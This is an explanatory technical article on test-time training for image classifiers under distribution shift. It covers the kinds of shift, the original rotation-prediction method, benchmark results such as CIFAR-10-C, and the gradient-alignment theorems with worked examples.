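# Test-time training on unlabelled inputs under distribution shift

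## Distribution shift and what it means to train on a test input

Test-time training (TTT) is a machine-learning technique for inputs that differ from the data a model learned from. Engineers usually fit a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to a training set, then freeze them and run the same model on every later input. TTT instead adjusts some of the parameters on each input before making a prediction, using an objective that doesn't require the correct answer. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* and tested it on image classifiers. Later work applied it to video, robot control and language models.

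A model can be accurate on data like its training data and perform poorly on other data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) gives the examples of pictures from different cameras, road scenes from different cities and scans from different hospitals' machines. Labels for the new conditions rarely exist when the model is used, but the inputs do, and test-time training tries to use them to improve the model's predictions.

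### Kinds of distribution shift

Training examples, each an input x with its correct label y, come from a source distribution p(x, y). Test examples come from a target distribution over the same space of pairs. Distribution shift means that the two distributions differ. Each can be factored as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y), and the usual names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the rule linking input to label, p(y|x), stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. A cartoon of a cat is still labelled "cat", but its pixels are very different from those of the training photographs.

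Label shift is a change in how common each label is, p(y), while the inputs belonging to each label stay the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector built in August, when 0.1% of the patients in its training data had the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Infected lungs look the same on an X-ray in January as in August, but far more patients have them.

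Concept shift changes p(y|x), so the same input now has a different correct label. In an example from *Dive into Deep Learning*, American names for soft drinks vary by region, so a system trained in one region will use the wrong word in another. Real shifts often combine these types. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe covariate and label shift as frequently occurring together.

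Test-time training has only unlabelled inputs to work with, so it matters which of these shifts those inputs can reveal. Covariate shift is often visible in a single input, as when a photograph shows sensor noise or fog. Sun and colleagues call the test input a "hint" about the distribution it came from. That word seems suitably cautious, because one noisy photograph might be the first of thousands or a single bad exposure in a clean stream. The difference hardly matters if the method resets after each photograph, but it matters a good deal if the method keeps its changes for later inputs.

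One X-ray, by contrast, carries almost no information about how common pneumonia has become. A large batch does, provided label shift is the only thing going on. Suppose the detector flags 60% of true cases and 0.05% of healthy patients, rates its builders can measure on labelled source data. If it now flags 5% of everyone, the true rate q satisfies

0.6q + 0.0005(1 − q) = 0.05,

which puts q at about 8.3%, well above what the raw predictions suggest. Lipton and colleagues do this for any number of classes by inverting the table of how often the classifier confuses each class with each other. The method fails if the classifier cannot separate some of the classes, or if a class appears in use that was absent from training.

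Test-time training on unlabelled inputs cannot correct pure concept shift, where the labels change meaning but the inputs stay the same. Dive into Deep Learning describes the extreme case, in which every "cat" becomes a "dog" and every "dog" a "cat", while the pictures don't change. No number of unlabelled pictures would reveal the swap. More generally, adaptation is impossible without some assumption about how source and target are related. Most work on test-time training assumes covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the labels keep their meaning.

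### Letting the parameters depend on the input

An ordinary model computes its prediction as f(x; θ), where the parameters θ are the same for every input x. Training finds θ by repeated gradient steps. A loss function measures how wrong the output is, its gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each step moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and predicts θx, with θ = 2, x = 2 and a correct answer of 6. The model outputs 4, and half the squared error is 2. The derivative of that loss with respect to θ is −(6 − 4) × 2 = −4, so a gradient descent step with learning rate 0.1 moves θ to 2.4. The output becomes 4.8 and the loss falls to 0.72. Calculating this step requires the correct answer, which isn't available at test time.

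Test-time training therefore takes the step on a different loss, ℓ, which depends on x alone:

θ(x) = θ − η∇ℓ(x; θ),

where η is the learning rate. The prediction is then f(x; θ(x)). Sun and colleagues state the rule compactly: the parameters may depend on the test input but not on its unknown label. Their own loss came from an auxiliary task, predicting how far an image had been rotated, for which the computer can make the correct answers itself by doing the rotating. Other methods train on the model's own predictions, for instance by entropy minimisation, which pushes the predicted probabilities to concentrate on fewer answers. After the prediction, the procedure can restore the source model (the model as originally trained) or carry the update over to the next input.

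Sun and colleagues describe the gain as a move from a fixed to a variable decision boundary. For a given network, a mapping from inputs to answers is fixed if one setting of θ reproduces it on every x. It is variable if each x has some setting, possibly a different one each time, that gives the mapping's answer. They acknowledge that a big enough network could represent any mapping with one setting, but argue that no finite training set would suffice to find the right mapping in so large a space without prior knowledge, whereas test-time training does extra fitting only for the inputs that turn up. The definition of a variable mapping is easy to meet, because for most networks and most inputs, every possible answer, right or wrong, has some parameter setting that produces it. The added freedom therefore helps only if the label-free loss moves θ towards a good setting.

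Fitting a model to the case at hand is older than deep learning. In 1992 Bottou and Vapnik proposed local learning, which trains on the stored examples nearest to each test input before predicting for it. Transductive learning, which Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik described in 1998, uses the unlabelled test inputs while fitting the classifier, on the principle that one should look for the particular answers one needs rather than a general rule. Transductive learning usually needs many test inputs to be effective, according to *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023). Shocher, Cohen and Irani came closer to test-time training in 2018 with a method for super-resolution, the task of adding detail to a coarse image. Their method shrinks the test image, trains a network to recover the original from the shrunken copy, and then applies that network to the original to enlarge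 it. Sun and colleagues name this method as a key inspiration.

### Neighbouring problem settings

Several lines of research, some older and some newer, also use unlabelled data from the target distribution. They differ mainly in what data they need and when they need it.

Unsupervised domain adaptation assumes that unlabelled target data are available during training, alongside the labelled source data, so the learner can look for features that work for both. Sun and colleagues object that this helps only with that target distribution, which someone has to anticipate. Source-free domain adaptation adapts the trained model without the source data, which suits hospitals and others who cannot share records. It still requires collecting the entire target set first, and may pass over it many times before making any final prediction.

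| Setting | Source data during adaptation | Unlabelled target data | When predictions come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Labelled source set | A target set, available in training | After training |
| Source-free domain adaptation | None | The whole target set, many passes | After the last pass |
| Test-time training on one input | Usually none | That input | Right after its update |
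| Online adaptation | Usually none | Each input or batch once, in order | As the stream runs |

Test-time adaptation (TTA) refers to methods that adjust a trained model to unlabelled test data. Liang and colleagues include source-free adaptation, adaptation to a single small batch, and adaptation to a stream. Some TTA methods take no gradient step and instead alter the input, recompute a few statistics, or store summaries of past inputs for comparison. TTA excludes what Niu and colleagues call test-time scaling, where a model uses more computation on a problem, by reasoning longer or sampling many answers, and typically keeps the same parameters.

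Researchers use the narrower term, "test-time training", in different ways. Niu and colleagues reserve it for methods that prepare an auxiliary task while the source model is still in training, and use "fully test-time adaptation" for methods that start from a finished model. The difference matters in practice because someone who downloads a model usually cannot go back and retrain it. But both groups of methods take the same kind of step at test time, so here "test-time training" covers any label-free parameter update on a test input before the model makes its prediction for that input.

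### Two other things with the same name

"Test-time training" can also mean fine-tuning a language model on examples related to the test question. *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (2025) cites work by Hardt and Sun, who retrieve the stored texts most similar to a prompt and train on those. It also cites Akyürek and colleagues, who worked on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that each come with a few solved examples. They transformed these examples to make more training data. In these cases, the model is trained on other documents or on solved demonstrations.

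The name also belongs to a type of network layer. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun and colleagues replaced attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates the parts of its input to one another, with what they called a TTT layer. Such a layer can read a sequence piece by piece and keep a matrix W as its memory. *Vision-TTT* (2026) writes the update for the piece at position t as

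W_t = W_{t−1} − η∇ℓ(W_{t−1}; x_t),

and the layer's output as W_t x_t. This looks just like a test-time training step, and historically it grew out of one. But the updates run during ordinary training as well, as part of the network's normal computation, and their purpose is to compress a long context into W. *TTT in VLA Models* (2026) describes the change as one from adaptation to memory, and places the more recent architectures Titans and TTT-E2E on the memory side. Neither the layers nor the fine-tuning on demonstrations and neighbours is the subject here.

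### Normalisation layers and LoRA

A method has to choose which parameters to update, and two small sets come up often. A normalisation layer sits between the other layers of a network and keeps their outputs, the activations, on a steady scale. It subtracts a mean μ from each activation a and divides by a standard deviation σ, then applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

output = γ(a − μ)/σ + β.

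Batch normalisation computes μ and σ over a whole batch of inputs during training and ordinarily switches to stored averages afterwards. Those averages describe the source data, so they can be wrong under distribution shift. Recomputing μ and σ on test data is itself a simple form of adaptation, but it needs a reasonably large and varied batch. Group normalisation computes them within each input, so it does not depend on batch size. Sun and colleagues chose it because their batches held only altered copies of one image. The scales and shifts are a tiny share of a network's parameters, so updating them takes little compute. Tent, an early method based on entropy minimisation, updates only these parameters.

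LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, serves the same purpose in large language models. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds to it a product BA of two thin matrices, so that only A and B need training. A 4,096 by 4,096 W has about 16.8 million frozen numbers. With an inner dimension (the rank) of 8, A and B together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. An update is also easy to undo, because restoring A and B to their starting values recovers the source model.

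### The test sets

Most image experiments start from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and the shifted test sets are variations on these datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C by damaging the original evaluation images with software. There are 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of each test set:

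- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Many of the corruptions imitate a physical cause. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, and motion blur when the camera moves quickly. Models may train on the clean images but should not train on the corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that clean error on ImageNet fell from 43.5% for AlexNet to 23.9% for ResNet-50. But the accuracy that networks lost under corruption, relative to the accuracy AlexNet lost, did not shrink and if anything grew slightly. Their summary score also divides a model's errors by AlexNet's, while Sun and colleagues report plain error or accuracy at severity 5, so figures from different papers are not always on the same scale.

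These datasets show nearly pure covariate shift, because each damaged image keeps the label of the clean one and the class proportions do not change. This makes them convenient but also rather favourable to test-time training, since covariate shift is the easiest kind to detect from a single input.

The shift in CIFAR-10.1 is subtler. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected about 2,000 new images from the same source as CIFAR-10, following the original procedure as closely as they could and running no classifier until the set was complete. Widely used networks still dropped from about 93% accuracy to about 85%, and the best model from 97% to 93%. The models kept nearly the same ranking, which is evidence against the idea that years of tuning on the old test set had caused the drop. The actual cause is hard to identify, which makes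 the set a useful test for a method that claims to need no advance description of the shift. However, Recht and colleagues calculate that 2,000 images determine an accuracy near 90% only to within about one percentage point either way, so a gain of less than a point on CIFAR-10.1 calls for some caution.

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, also from Hendrycks and collaborators, each cover 200 of the ImageNet classes. ImageNet-A has 7,500 unaltered photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, so that network's accuracy on them is low by design. ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions, such as paintings, cartoons, embroidery and sculptures, and comes closest to the cartoon cats of the textbook example.

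## The original method: one image, one auxiliary task, a few gradient steps

Sun and colleagues took their auxiliary task, rotation prediction, from Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis, who proposed it in 2018 as a way to learn image features without human labels. A program rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to predict the angle.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, explain why a task as simple as predicting rotation might teach a network something useful. A classifier may recognise a zebra by its stripes, but it can't tell from the stripes alone whether the zebra is upside down. To predict the rotation, the network has to represent the animal's shape, which presumably survives noise and blur better than fine texture.

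### Two branches on shared layers

The network is shaped like a Y. Its lower layers, with parameters θ_e, turn the image into features, numbers that describe it. Two branches take these features as input. The main branch, with parameters θ_m, outputs a probability for each class, and the rotation branch, with parameters θ_s, outputs one for each of the four angles. The branches have the same design except for the size of their last layer.

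Sun and colleagues built this from residual networks (ResNets) that were small even for 2020. ResNets are a standard kind of image model whose layers come in groups. The CIFAR-10 network had 26 layers in three groups, with the fork after the second. The ImageNet network had 18 layers in four groups, with the fork after the third.

Training fits all three sets of parameters together on n labelled images, by minimising

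(1/n) Σᵢ [ℓ_m(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ_e, θ_m) + ℓ_s(xᵢ; θ_e, θ_s)],

where ℓ_m is the classification loss and ℓ_s the rotation loss. Each is a cross-entropy, meaning minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, so a confident mistake costs a lot. Both losses shape θ_e, so the shared layers learn features that serve both tasks. Only the classification loss needs the label y, which leaves the rotation loss available at test time.

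### One noisy photograph, step by step

Suppose this network, trained on clean photographs, receives a picture of a dog covered in Gaussian noise. With its original parameters it would give "cat" a probability of 0.46 and "dog" 0.41. (The probabilities in this example are invented.) The procedure then runs as follows:

1. A program makes a batch of copies of the picture, cropping them at random and flipping some from left to right, exactly as it did during training. It turns the copies by angles that it records.
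2. The rotation branch predicts the angles. For a copy turned by 90 degrees it gives the right answer a probability of 0.40, so the loss on that copy is −ln 0.40, or about 0.92.
3. Gradient descent moves θ_e one small step in the direction that lowers the average loss over the batch.
4. The program repeats this with fresh batches from the same picture until it has taken ten steps. The right angle now gets a probability of 0.55, and the loss is down to about 0.60.
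5. The upright picture passes through the updated shared layers and the main branch, which now gives "dog" 0.48 and "cat" 0.40.
6. The program restores the original θ_e and moves on to the next picture.

In symbols, the ten steps look for an approximate solution to

θ_e* = argmin over θ_e of ℓ_s(x; θ_e, θ_s),

and the prediction uses the adapted parameters θ(x) = (θ_e*, θ_m).

The main branch's weights stay fixed, so its answer changes only because its input features change. The procedure includes no check that the new answer is better, and the same ten steps could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Sun and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of models, that a small step helps when the gradients of the main and auxiliary losses point in similar enough directions.

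Sun and colleagues found that updating the rotation branch along with the shared layers made a negligible difference. With a single step it would make no difference, because the update to the shared parameters θ_e depends only on the initial values of the shared and rotation-branch parameters.

They used a learning rate of 0.001, the same as in the last pass through the training data. They switched off momentum, which adds part of each earlier step to the next one, and weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. They used the same settings for every corruption and test set. This matters because a user who meets an unknown shift has no labelled examples for tuning them.

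### Why group normalisation replaced batch normalisation

Most ResNets use batch normalisation, which works badly with this method because the mean and variance of a batch containing only crops and flips of one image are poor estimates of those for images in general.

Batch normalisation also works poorly with small batches in ordinary training. In *Group Normalization* (2018), a ResNet-50 trained with two images per batch had an error of 34.7% with batch normalisation and 24.1% with group normalisation. With 32 images per batch, switching a larger ResNet from batch to group normalisation raised its error only slightly, from 22.0% to 22.4%.

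Sun and colleagues first tried to make batch normalisation work. Freezing the normalisation layers during the update left fewer shared parameters to adapt and reduced the gains. Updating only on images with a high rotation loss worked better, since a large improvement on those images could outweigh the harm from bad normalisation statistics. With that rule, average error on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 fell from 46.6% for the jointly trained network to 35.9%.

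This drop in error of almost 11 points is several times what the method achieved with group normalisation, but switching to group normalisation improved robustness more than test-time training did with the original layers. A plain group-normalised network had an error of 34.6% on the same images without adapting. A large gain from adaptation can therefore be a sign that the starting network was fragile.

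With batch normalisation, test-time training also raised the error on clean images from 7.5% to 7.9%. The batch-normalised version stopped working when Sun and colleagues kept the updates from one image to the next, because the inaccurate statistics did more damage over thousands of steps. Researchers still use group-normalised ResNets to test adaptation on single images, as in *MixTTA* (Jung, Kim and Lee, 2026).

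### Results against two baselines

Sun and colleagues compared their method with two networks that stay fixed at test time: a plain ResNet trained only to classify, and the jointly trained network with both branches. Test-time training starts from the jointly trained network, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the ten gradient steps.

The test sets included VID-Robust, a set of 1,109 short video clips in which the network classifies one frame from each clip. The ImageNet network classified frames from all 30 VID-Robust classes, and the CIFAR-10 network classified frames from the seven classes that are also in CIFAR-10. The table gives error rates for the version of the method that resets the network after each image. The figures for CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are averages over the 15 corruptions at severity 5.

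| Test set | Plain network, error (%) | Joint training, fixed weights | Test-time training with reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 8.9 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 34.6 | 33.3 | 31.0 |
| ImageNet, clean | 31.1 | 30.9 | 31.0 |
| ImageNet-C | 86.6 | 85.6 | 83.6 |
| VID-Robust, 30 classes | 37.3 | 36.5 | 36.2 |
| VID-Robust, 7 classes | 58.6 | 57.6 | 54.8 |

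Much of test-time training's gain over the plain network comes from the rotation task during training, so comparing the two directly would overstate the effect of the ten gradient steps. On CIFAR-10.1, joint training accounts for 0.7 of the 1.5 points gained. On clean CIFAR-10, it accounts for 0.8 of the 1.0 point gained and the updates add only 0.2, though Sun and colleagues saw that small gain consistently over several independent runs.

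Hendrycks and colleagues had found in 2019 that adding a rotation loss during training, with no change at test time, raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 72.3% to 76.9%. Accuracy on clean images rose only slightly, from 94.7% to 95.5%. Sun and colleagues describe their own joint training as a stronger version of this baseline, with an average error over all severities of 22.8%, against 28.6% for the baseline. But the published accuracy of 76.9% implies an error of 23.1%, which would make the two about equal, though the comparison is not exact because the 2019 average covers 19 corruption types instead of 15.

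The test-time updates contribute more when the corruption is worse. At severity 1 of CIFAR-10-C, average error falls from 15.5% for the plain network to 14.6% with joint training and 14.0% with test-time training, so joint training accounts for most of the gain. At severity 5, the updates account for nearly two thirds of the gain.

Test-time training did at least as well as joint training on all 75 corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. At severity 5, joint training alone had slightly higher error than the plain network on defocus blur, motion blur, zoom blur and contrast, but the test-time updates brought the error on all four below the plain network's. The plain network still had slightly lower error on a few milder corruptions, such as motion blur at severity 3, where its error was 18.6%, compared with 19.1% for test-time training.

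On ImageNet-C, the updates improved accuracy for all 15 corruptions, but from a very low base. With Gaussian noise at severity 5, accuracy rose from 2.1% to 3.1%. Consistent gains of this size are good evidence that the rotation loss carries some information about the main task, but they are too small to make the classifier usable on such images.

The CIFAR-10.1 result matters because nobody had described the dataset's shift in advance, and Sun and colleagues say theirs was the first method to improve an existing model on it. Its error rate was 0.8 points lower than joint training's, or 16 fewer mistakes on 2,000 images. Both networks were tested on the same images, so the difference is less noisy than either error rate alone. Its reliability still depends on how many answers the updates changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, which the error rates don't show. On the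 full VID-Robust set, the gain over joint training is 0.3 points, or about three frames, which is too few to mean much.

A fixed network can also do well on severe corruptions if it is trained for robustness. Sun and colleagues tested adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network on images altered to fool it. Its average error at severity 5 of CIFAR-10-C was 30.0%, slightly lower than that of test-time training with reset. But its error was 16.5% on clean images, about twice that of the other networks, and 73.6% on the contrast corruption. Test-time training improved accuracy on corrupted images without such losses.

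### A control the original experiments lacked

Neither baseline uses altered copies of the test image. In *MEMO*, Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021) tried such copies without a gradient step. They took a nearly identical group-normalised ResNet-26 with no rotation branch, made 32 altered copies of each test image, and averaged the network's predictions over them.

| Method | CIFAR-10, error (%) | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10-C, all severities |
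|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, fixed weights | 8.1 | 16.7 | 22.8 |
| Test-time training with reset | 7.9 | 15.9 | 21.5 |
| Averaging over copies, no update | 7.3 | 14.8 | 19.9 |

Averaging had the lowest error on all three test sets, although its network started with higher error than Sun and colleagues' plain network on two of them. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because Zhang and colleagues took the figures for test-time training from the original paper instead of running it themselves, and they made their copies with AugMix, a richer set of alterations than crops and flips.

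At severity 5, averaging reduced the error of Zhang and colleagues' network by 2.3 points, the same as test-time training's gain over joint training. But averaging raised the error on four of the 15 corruptions, including defocus blur, where it rose from 24.1% to 28.3%, while test-time training lowered the error on all 15. Since test-time training classifies only the upright picture, its gain over joint training has to come from the changed weights, though changing them was not clearly the best use of the extra computation.

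### What happened to the rotation version

The 2020 results come from small networks, and other methods soon surpassed them. In *TTT++*, Liu, Kothari and colleagues (2021) reran the rotation method on ResNet-50, a larger network, with batches of 256 test images instead of copies of one image. Error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 29.1% to 14.3%, a much larger drop than Sun and colleagues got from single images.

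Most of that drop may have little to do with rotation, because recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics on the test images alone lowered the error to 15.7%. These statistics caused trouble with single images, but they help when a batch contains hundreds of different images. The rotation task looks more useful on CIFAR-10.1, where recomputing the statistics raised the error from 12.1% to 14.1%, while the rotation method lowered it to 11.0%. Even so, Liu and colleagues judged the rotation method inferior overall to other kinds of test-time adaptation.

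Bartler, Bühler and colleagues (2021), in *MT3*, found that joint training may not produce an adaptable network when a different self-supervised loss replaces rotation. Joint training minimises the sum of the two losses, but it doesn't account for how an update on the self-supervised task affects the main task. Their procedure therefore includes the update in training. It takes a few gradient steps without labels, measures classification loss with the adapted parameters, and adjusts the starting parameters to reduce that loss.

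In *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022), Sun and colleagues replaced the rotation task with reconstructing hidden parts of the image. Ye, Shao and colleagues, in *Low-Rank Test-Time Training for Pre-Trained Point Cloud Models* (2026), say that auxiliary tasks of this general kind are now the norm, but criticise them for being too weakly coupled to the main task.

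## Why improving a label-free task can improve the real one

Predicting a photograph's rotation has no obvious connection with telling dogs from cats, and no step of the procedure looks at the label. The usual explanation of why the answer can improve anyway is an argument about gradients. It has three premises:

1. The auxiliary loss and the main loss depend on some of the same parameters.
2. On this input, the gradients of the two losses with respect to those parameters point in similar directions.
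3. The step is small enough that the gradients remain a good guide for its whole length.

If all three hold, a step that lowers the auxiliary loss also lowers the main loss on this input. The two gradients point in "similar directions" when their inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) is positive, which means the angle between them is less than 90 degrees.

### The gradient theorem

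Sun and colleagues state a version of this argument as a theorem. They assume that the main loss ℓ_m is differentiable and convex in the parameters θ, so it has no separate valleys to get stuck in. They also assume that ℓ_m is β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved, and that neither loss ever has a gradient longer than G. Take any input x and label y for which

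⟨∇ℓ_m(x, y; θ), ∇ℓ_s(x; θ)⟩ > ε,

where ε is positive. Then one gradient step on the auxiliary loss ℓ_s, with learning rate η = ε/(βG²), makes ℓ_m strictly smaller.

The proof is short. Write g for the auxiliary gradient. Smoothness limits how much the curvature of ℓ_m can spoil the step:

ℓ_m(θ − ηg) ≤ ℓ_m(θ) − η⟨∇ℓ_m, g⟩ + ½βη²‖g‖².

The middle term is the reduction in the main loss from alignment, which is more than ηε. The last term bounds the increase from curvature and is at most ½βη²G². At the theorem's learning rate, the reduction exceeds ε²/(βG²) and the increase is at most ε²/(2βG²), so the main loss falls by more than ε²/(2βG²).

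Sun and colleagues' proof first considers an ideal step size, then uses convexity to extend the result to the fixed one. But the inequality above holds for any smooth function, so the result for a single step doesn't require convexity. This matters because the loss of a deep network isn't convex.

The theorem shows that a safe learning rate exists but does not identify it, because nobody knows β, G or ε for a real network and an unlabelled input. It also covers only one step, whereas the standard procedure takes ten, and the gradients could stop being aligned during those steps. Covering only one step may not matter much for rotation. In preliminary tests, Sun and colleagues found that one step at a learning rate of 0.01 did almost as well as ten steps at 0.001.

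### A network small enough to work by hand

Sun and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a network of two linear layers. A shared matrix A turns the input x into features Ax. The main branch predicts vᵀAx and the auxiliary branch predicts wᵀAx, where v and w are fixed vectors. Each loss is half the squared error.

Let A be the identity matrix, x = (1, 0) and v = (1, 0), and let the true label be 2. The network predicts 1, so its main loss is 0.5. Let w = (0.5, 0.5), and suppose the auxiliary label is 1 higher than the auxiliary prediction. A gradient step on the auxiliary loss then adds ηw to the features. With η = 0.5, the features go from (1, 0) to (1.25, 0.25), the prediction rises to 1.25, and the main loss falls to 0.281.

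The table compares this step with two others. In each case the auxiliary error starts at 1 and both losses start at 0.5.

| w | Learning rate | Auxiliary loss after | Prediction after | Main loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.281 | 1.25 | 0.281 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.281 | 0.75 | 0.781 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 5 | 1.125 | 3.5 | 1.125 |

For this network, the inner product of the gradients equals

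(main error) × (auxiliary error) × (v·w) × (x·x).

The inner product is positive if the two predictions err in the same direction and the two branches read the features in a similar way, or if neither is true. With the first w, the inner product is 0.5, and any learning rate below 4 reduces the main loss. A rate of 2 brings the loss to zero, while a rate of 5 overshoots far enough to increase it. With the second w, the inner product is −0.5, so a step of any size makes the prediction worse.

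The auxiliary loss falls by the same amount in the first two rows, but the main loss falls in one and rises in the other, so the auxiliary loss alone is not enough to tell whether the main loss fell or rose.

Training until the auxiliary loss reaches zero can also increase the main loss. Suppose the true label is 1.2 instead of 2, so that the network starts nearly right, with a main loss of 0.02. The gradients of the two losses still agree, but a step of 2, which removes the auxiliary error, takes the prediction to 2 and raises the main loss to 0.32.

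### The premises in real networks

Sun and colleagues' Y-shaped network satisfies the first premise by design, since its two branches share layers. But sharing layers helps little if they were trained on only one of the tasks. *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap* (2022) covers reconstructing images from incomplete measurements. There, test-time updates to a network trained only with the supervised loss brought minimal improvement when the anatomy changed and none when the dataset changed. The updates helped only when training had also included the self-supervised loss. Even then, the third premise failed without early stopping, because the network eventually overfitted to the measurement.

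To test the second premise, Sun and colleagues computed the inner product of the two gradients on the shared layers for all 75 corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. The average inner product on each version correlated with the improvement from test-time training, at 0.93 when they reset the network after each image and 0.89 when they kept the updates.

Those correlations are high, and they come from a deep network to which the convex theorem doesn't strictly apply. However, each of the 75 points is an average over a whole test set, so the result shows which corruptions benefit but gives little information about which photographs do. Severity may also explain part of the correlation. Heavier corruption tends to raise both losses, which lengthens both gradients and so increases their inner product. It also leaves more mistakes to correct.

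The inner product can't be used as a check at test time, because the main gradient depends on the true label. If the true label in the two-layer example were 0 instead of 2, the input, network and auxiliary error would be unchanged, and the step with the first w would still take the prediction from 1 to 1.25. But this would move it away from the right answer, and the main loss would rise to 0.781.

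Averaging the inner product over every possible label, weighted by the model's own probabilities, can't replace the missing label, because for a cross-entropy loss this average is always exactly zero. Suppose a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.4 and "cat" 0.6. If the right answer is "dog", the main gradient is −0.6 times a certain vector, and if it is "cat", the gradient is 0.4 times the same vector. The weighted sum is 0.4 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0. So if the model's probabilities were accurate, no small auxiliary step would be expected to help. An update can help only where those probabilities are wrong in a direction that the auxiliary gradient tracks.

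### An objection, and a second theorem

In *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, Yossi Gandelsman, Yu Sun and two colleagues call the gradient theory "intuitive but shallow", although Sun was the first author of the paper that proposed it. They argue that it replaces one unknown, the test distribution, with another, an auxiliary task whose gradients agree with those of the main task, and that it gives no example of such a task.

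The theorem gives a condition that must hold for an update to help, but no reason why rotation, or any other task, would meet it. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore set out to prove that reconstruction, one particular auxiliary task, helps. They analyse a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input and then rebuilds it. This model is equivalent to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most.

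They make the following assumptions:

- The training inputs have a known covariance matrix Σ. Its main direction u₁ has variance σ₁, and all the other directions have the same smaller variance σ.
- The label is y = w u₁ᵀx, where w is a known number, so only the main direction matters.
- At test time the user sees x̃ = Rx instead of x, where R is an unknown rotation or reflection.

The fixed model ignores the corruption and predicts w u₁ᵀx̃. The adapted model first mixes the training covariance with a crude estimate from the single test input,

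M(α) = (1 − α)Σ + αx̃x̃ᵀ,

and then uses the main direction of M(α) in place of u₁. The theorem states that some α above zero gives a lower average error than α = 0.

For example, in two dimensions, let σ₁ = 10, σ = 1 and w = 1, and let the corruption rotate every input by 60 degrees. An input (4, 0) with label 4 becomes (2, 3.46), and the fixed model predicts 2. With α = 0.1, the main direction turns by about five degrees and the prediction rises to 2.32. With α = 1, the training data have no effect and the main direction is the direction of the test input, so the prediction is the input's length. That matches the label here, but an input (0, 4), whose label is 0, would also get 4 or −4.

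Gandelsman and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. The fixed model is biased because its training data don't represent the test distribution. A model built from one input doesn't have this bias, but it varies greatly from input to input. Taking a few gradient steps from the trained weights is a compromise between the two, and the number and size of the steps play the role of α.

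The proof supports a somewhat narrower conclusion than the theorem states. It requires the cosine of the angle between the old and new main directions to lie between 0 and 1. Gandelsman and colleagues call this condition very mild, but it excludes any corruption that turns the main direction by 90 degrees or more. Under this condition, the proof shows that the adapted direction, averaged over test inputs, begins to move towards the correct one as α rises from zero. Proving that average error falls requires a further step, because the model applies each adapted direction to the same input that produced it.

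In this model, a small α always increases the prediction's magnitude without changing its sign. That helps if the fixed model's predictions are too small, as they are when the main direction holds most of the variance. If the variance is nearly the same in all directions, larger predictions are worse on average. So even in a linear model with a specified auxiliary task, whether adaptation helps depends on the data, and the user must still choose α without a label.

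### Features that drift

Both theorems describe small updates from a good starting point. Liu and colleagues studied what happens when the shift is large and the updates continue. They built an artificial problem with data in the shape of two interlocking half-moons. The main task was to predict which moon a point belonged to, and the auxiliary task was to predict which side of a straight line it lay on. The line ran between the moons, so the two answers usually agreed.

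A small network learned both tasks with over 99% accuracy. Liu and colleagues then moved and rotated the data in 150 ways and applied test-time training. It worked well after mild shifts, but its benefit shrank quickly as the shifts grew. In one severe case, it pushed the boundary between the moons further from its correct position.

Adaptation failed here because the main branch relies on features being laid out as they were in training, and a severe shift moves them to a region on which neither branch was trained. Any rearrangement of the features that makes the auxiliary branch's predictions correct lowers the auxiliary loss, even if it makes the main branch's predictions wrong. The two tasks were closely related, so an unrelated auxiliary task can't explain the failure.

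Their remedy, part of the method TTT++, is to keep the features where the main branch expects them. After training, a program stores the mean μ and covariance Σ of the training features. At test time the update minimises the auxiliary loss plus a penalty,

‖μ − μ′‖² + ‖Σ − Σ′‖²,

where μ′ and Σ′ come from the test features. The full method applies this penalty both to the shared features and to the output of the auxiliary branch. In the severe half-moon case, it raised accuracy from 50% to 93%.

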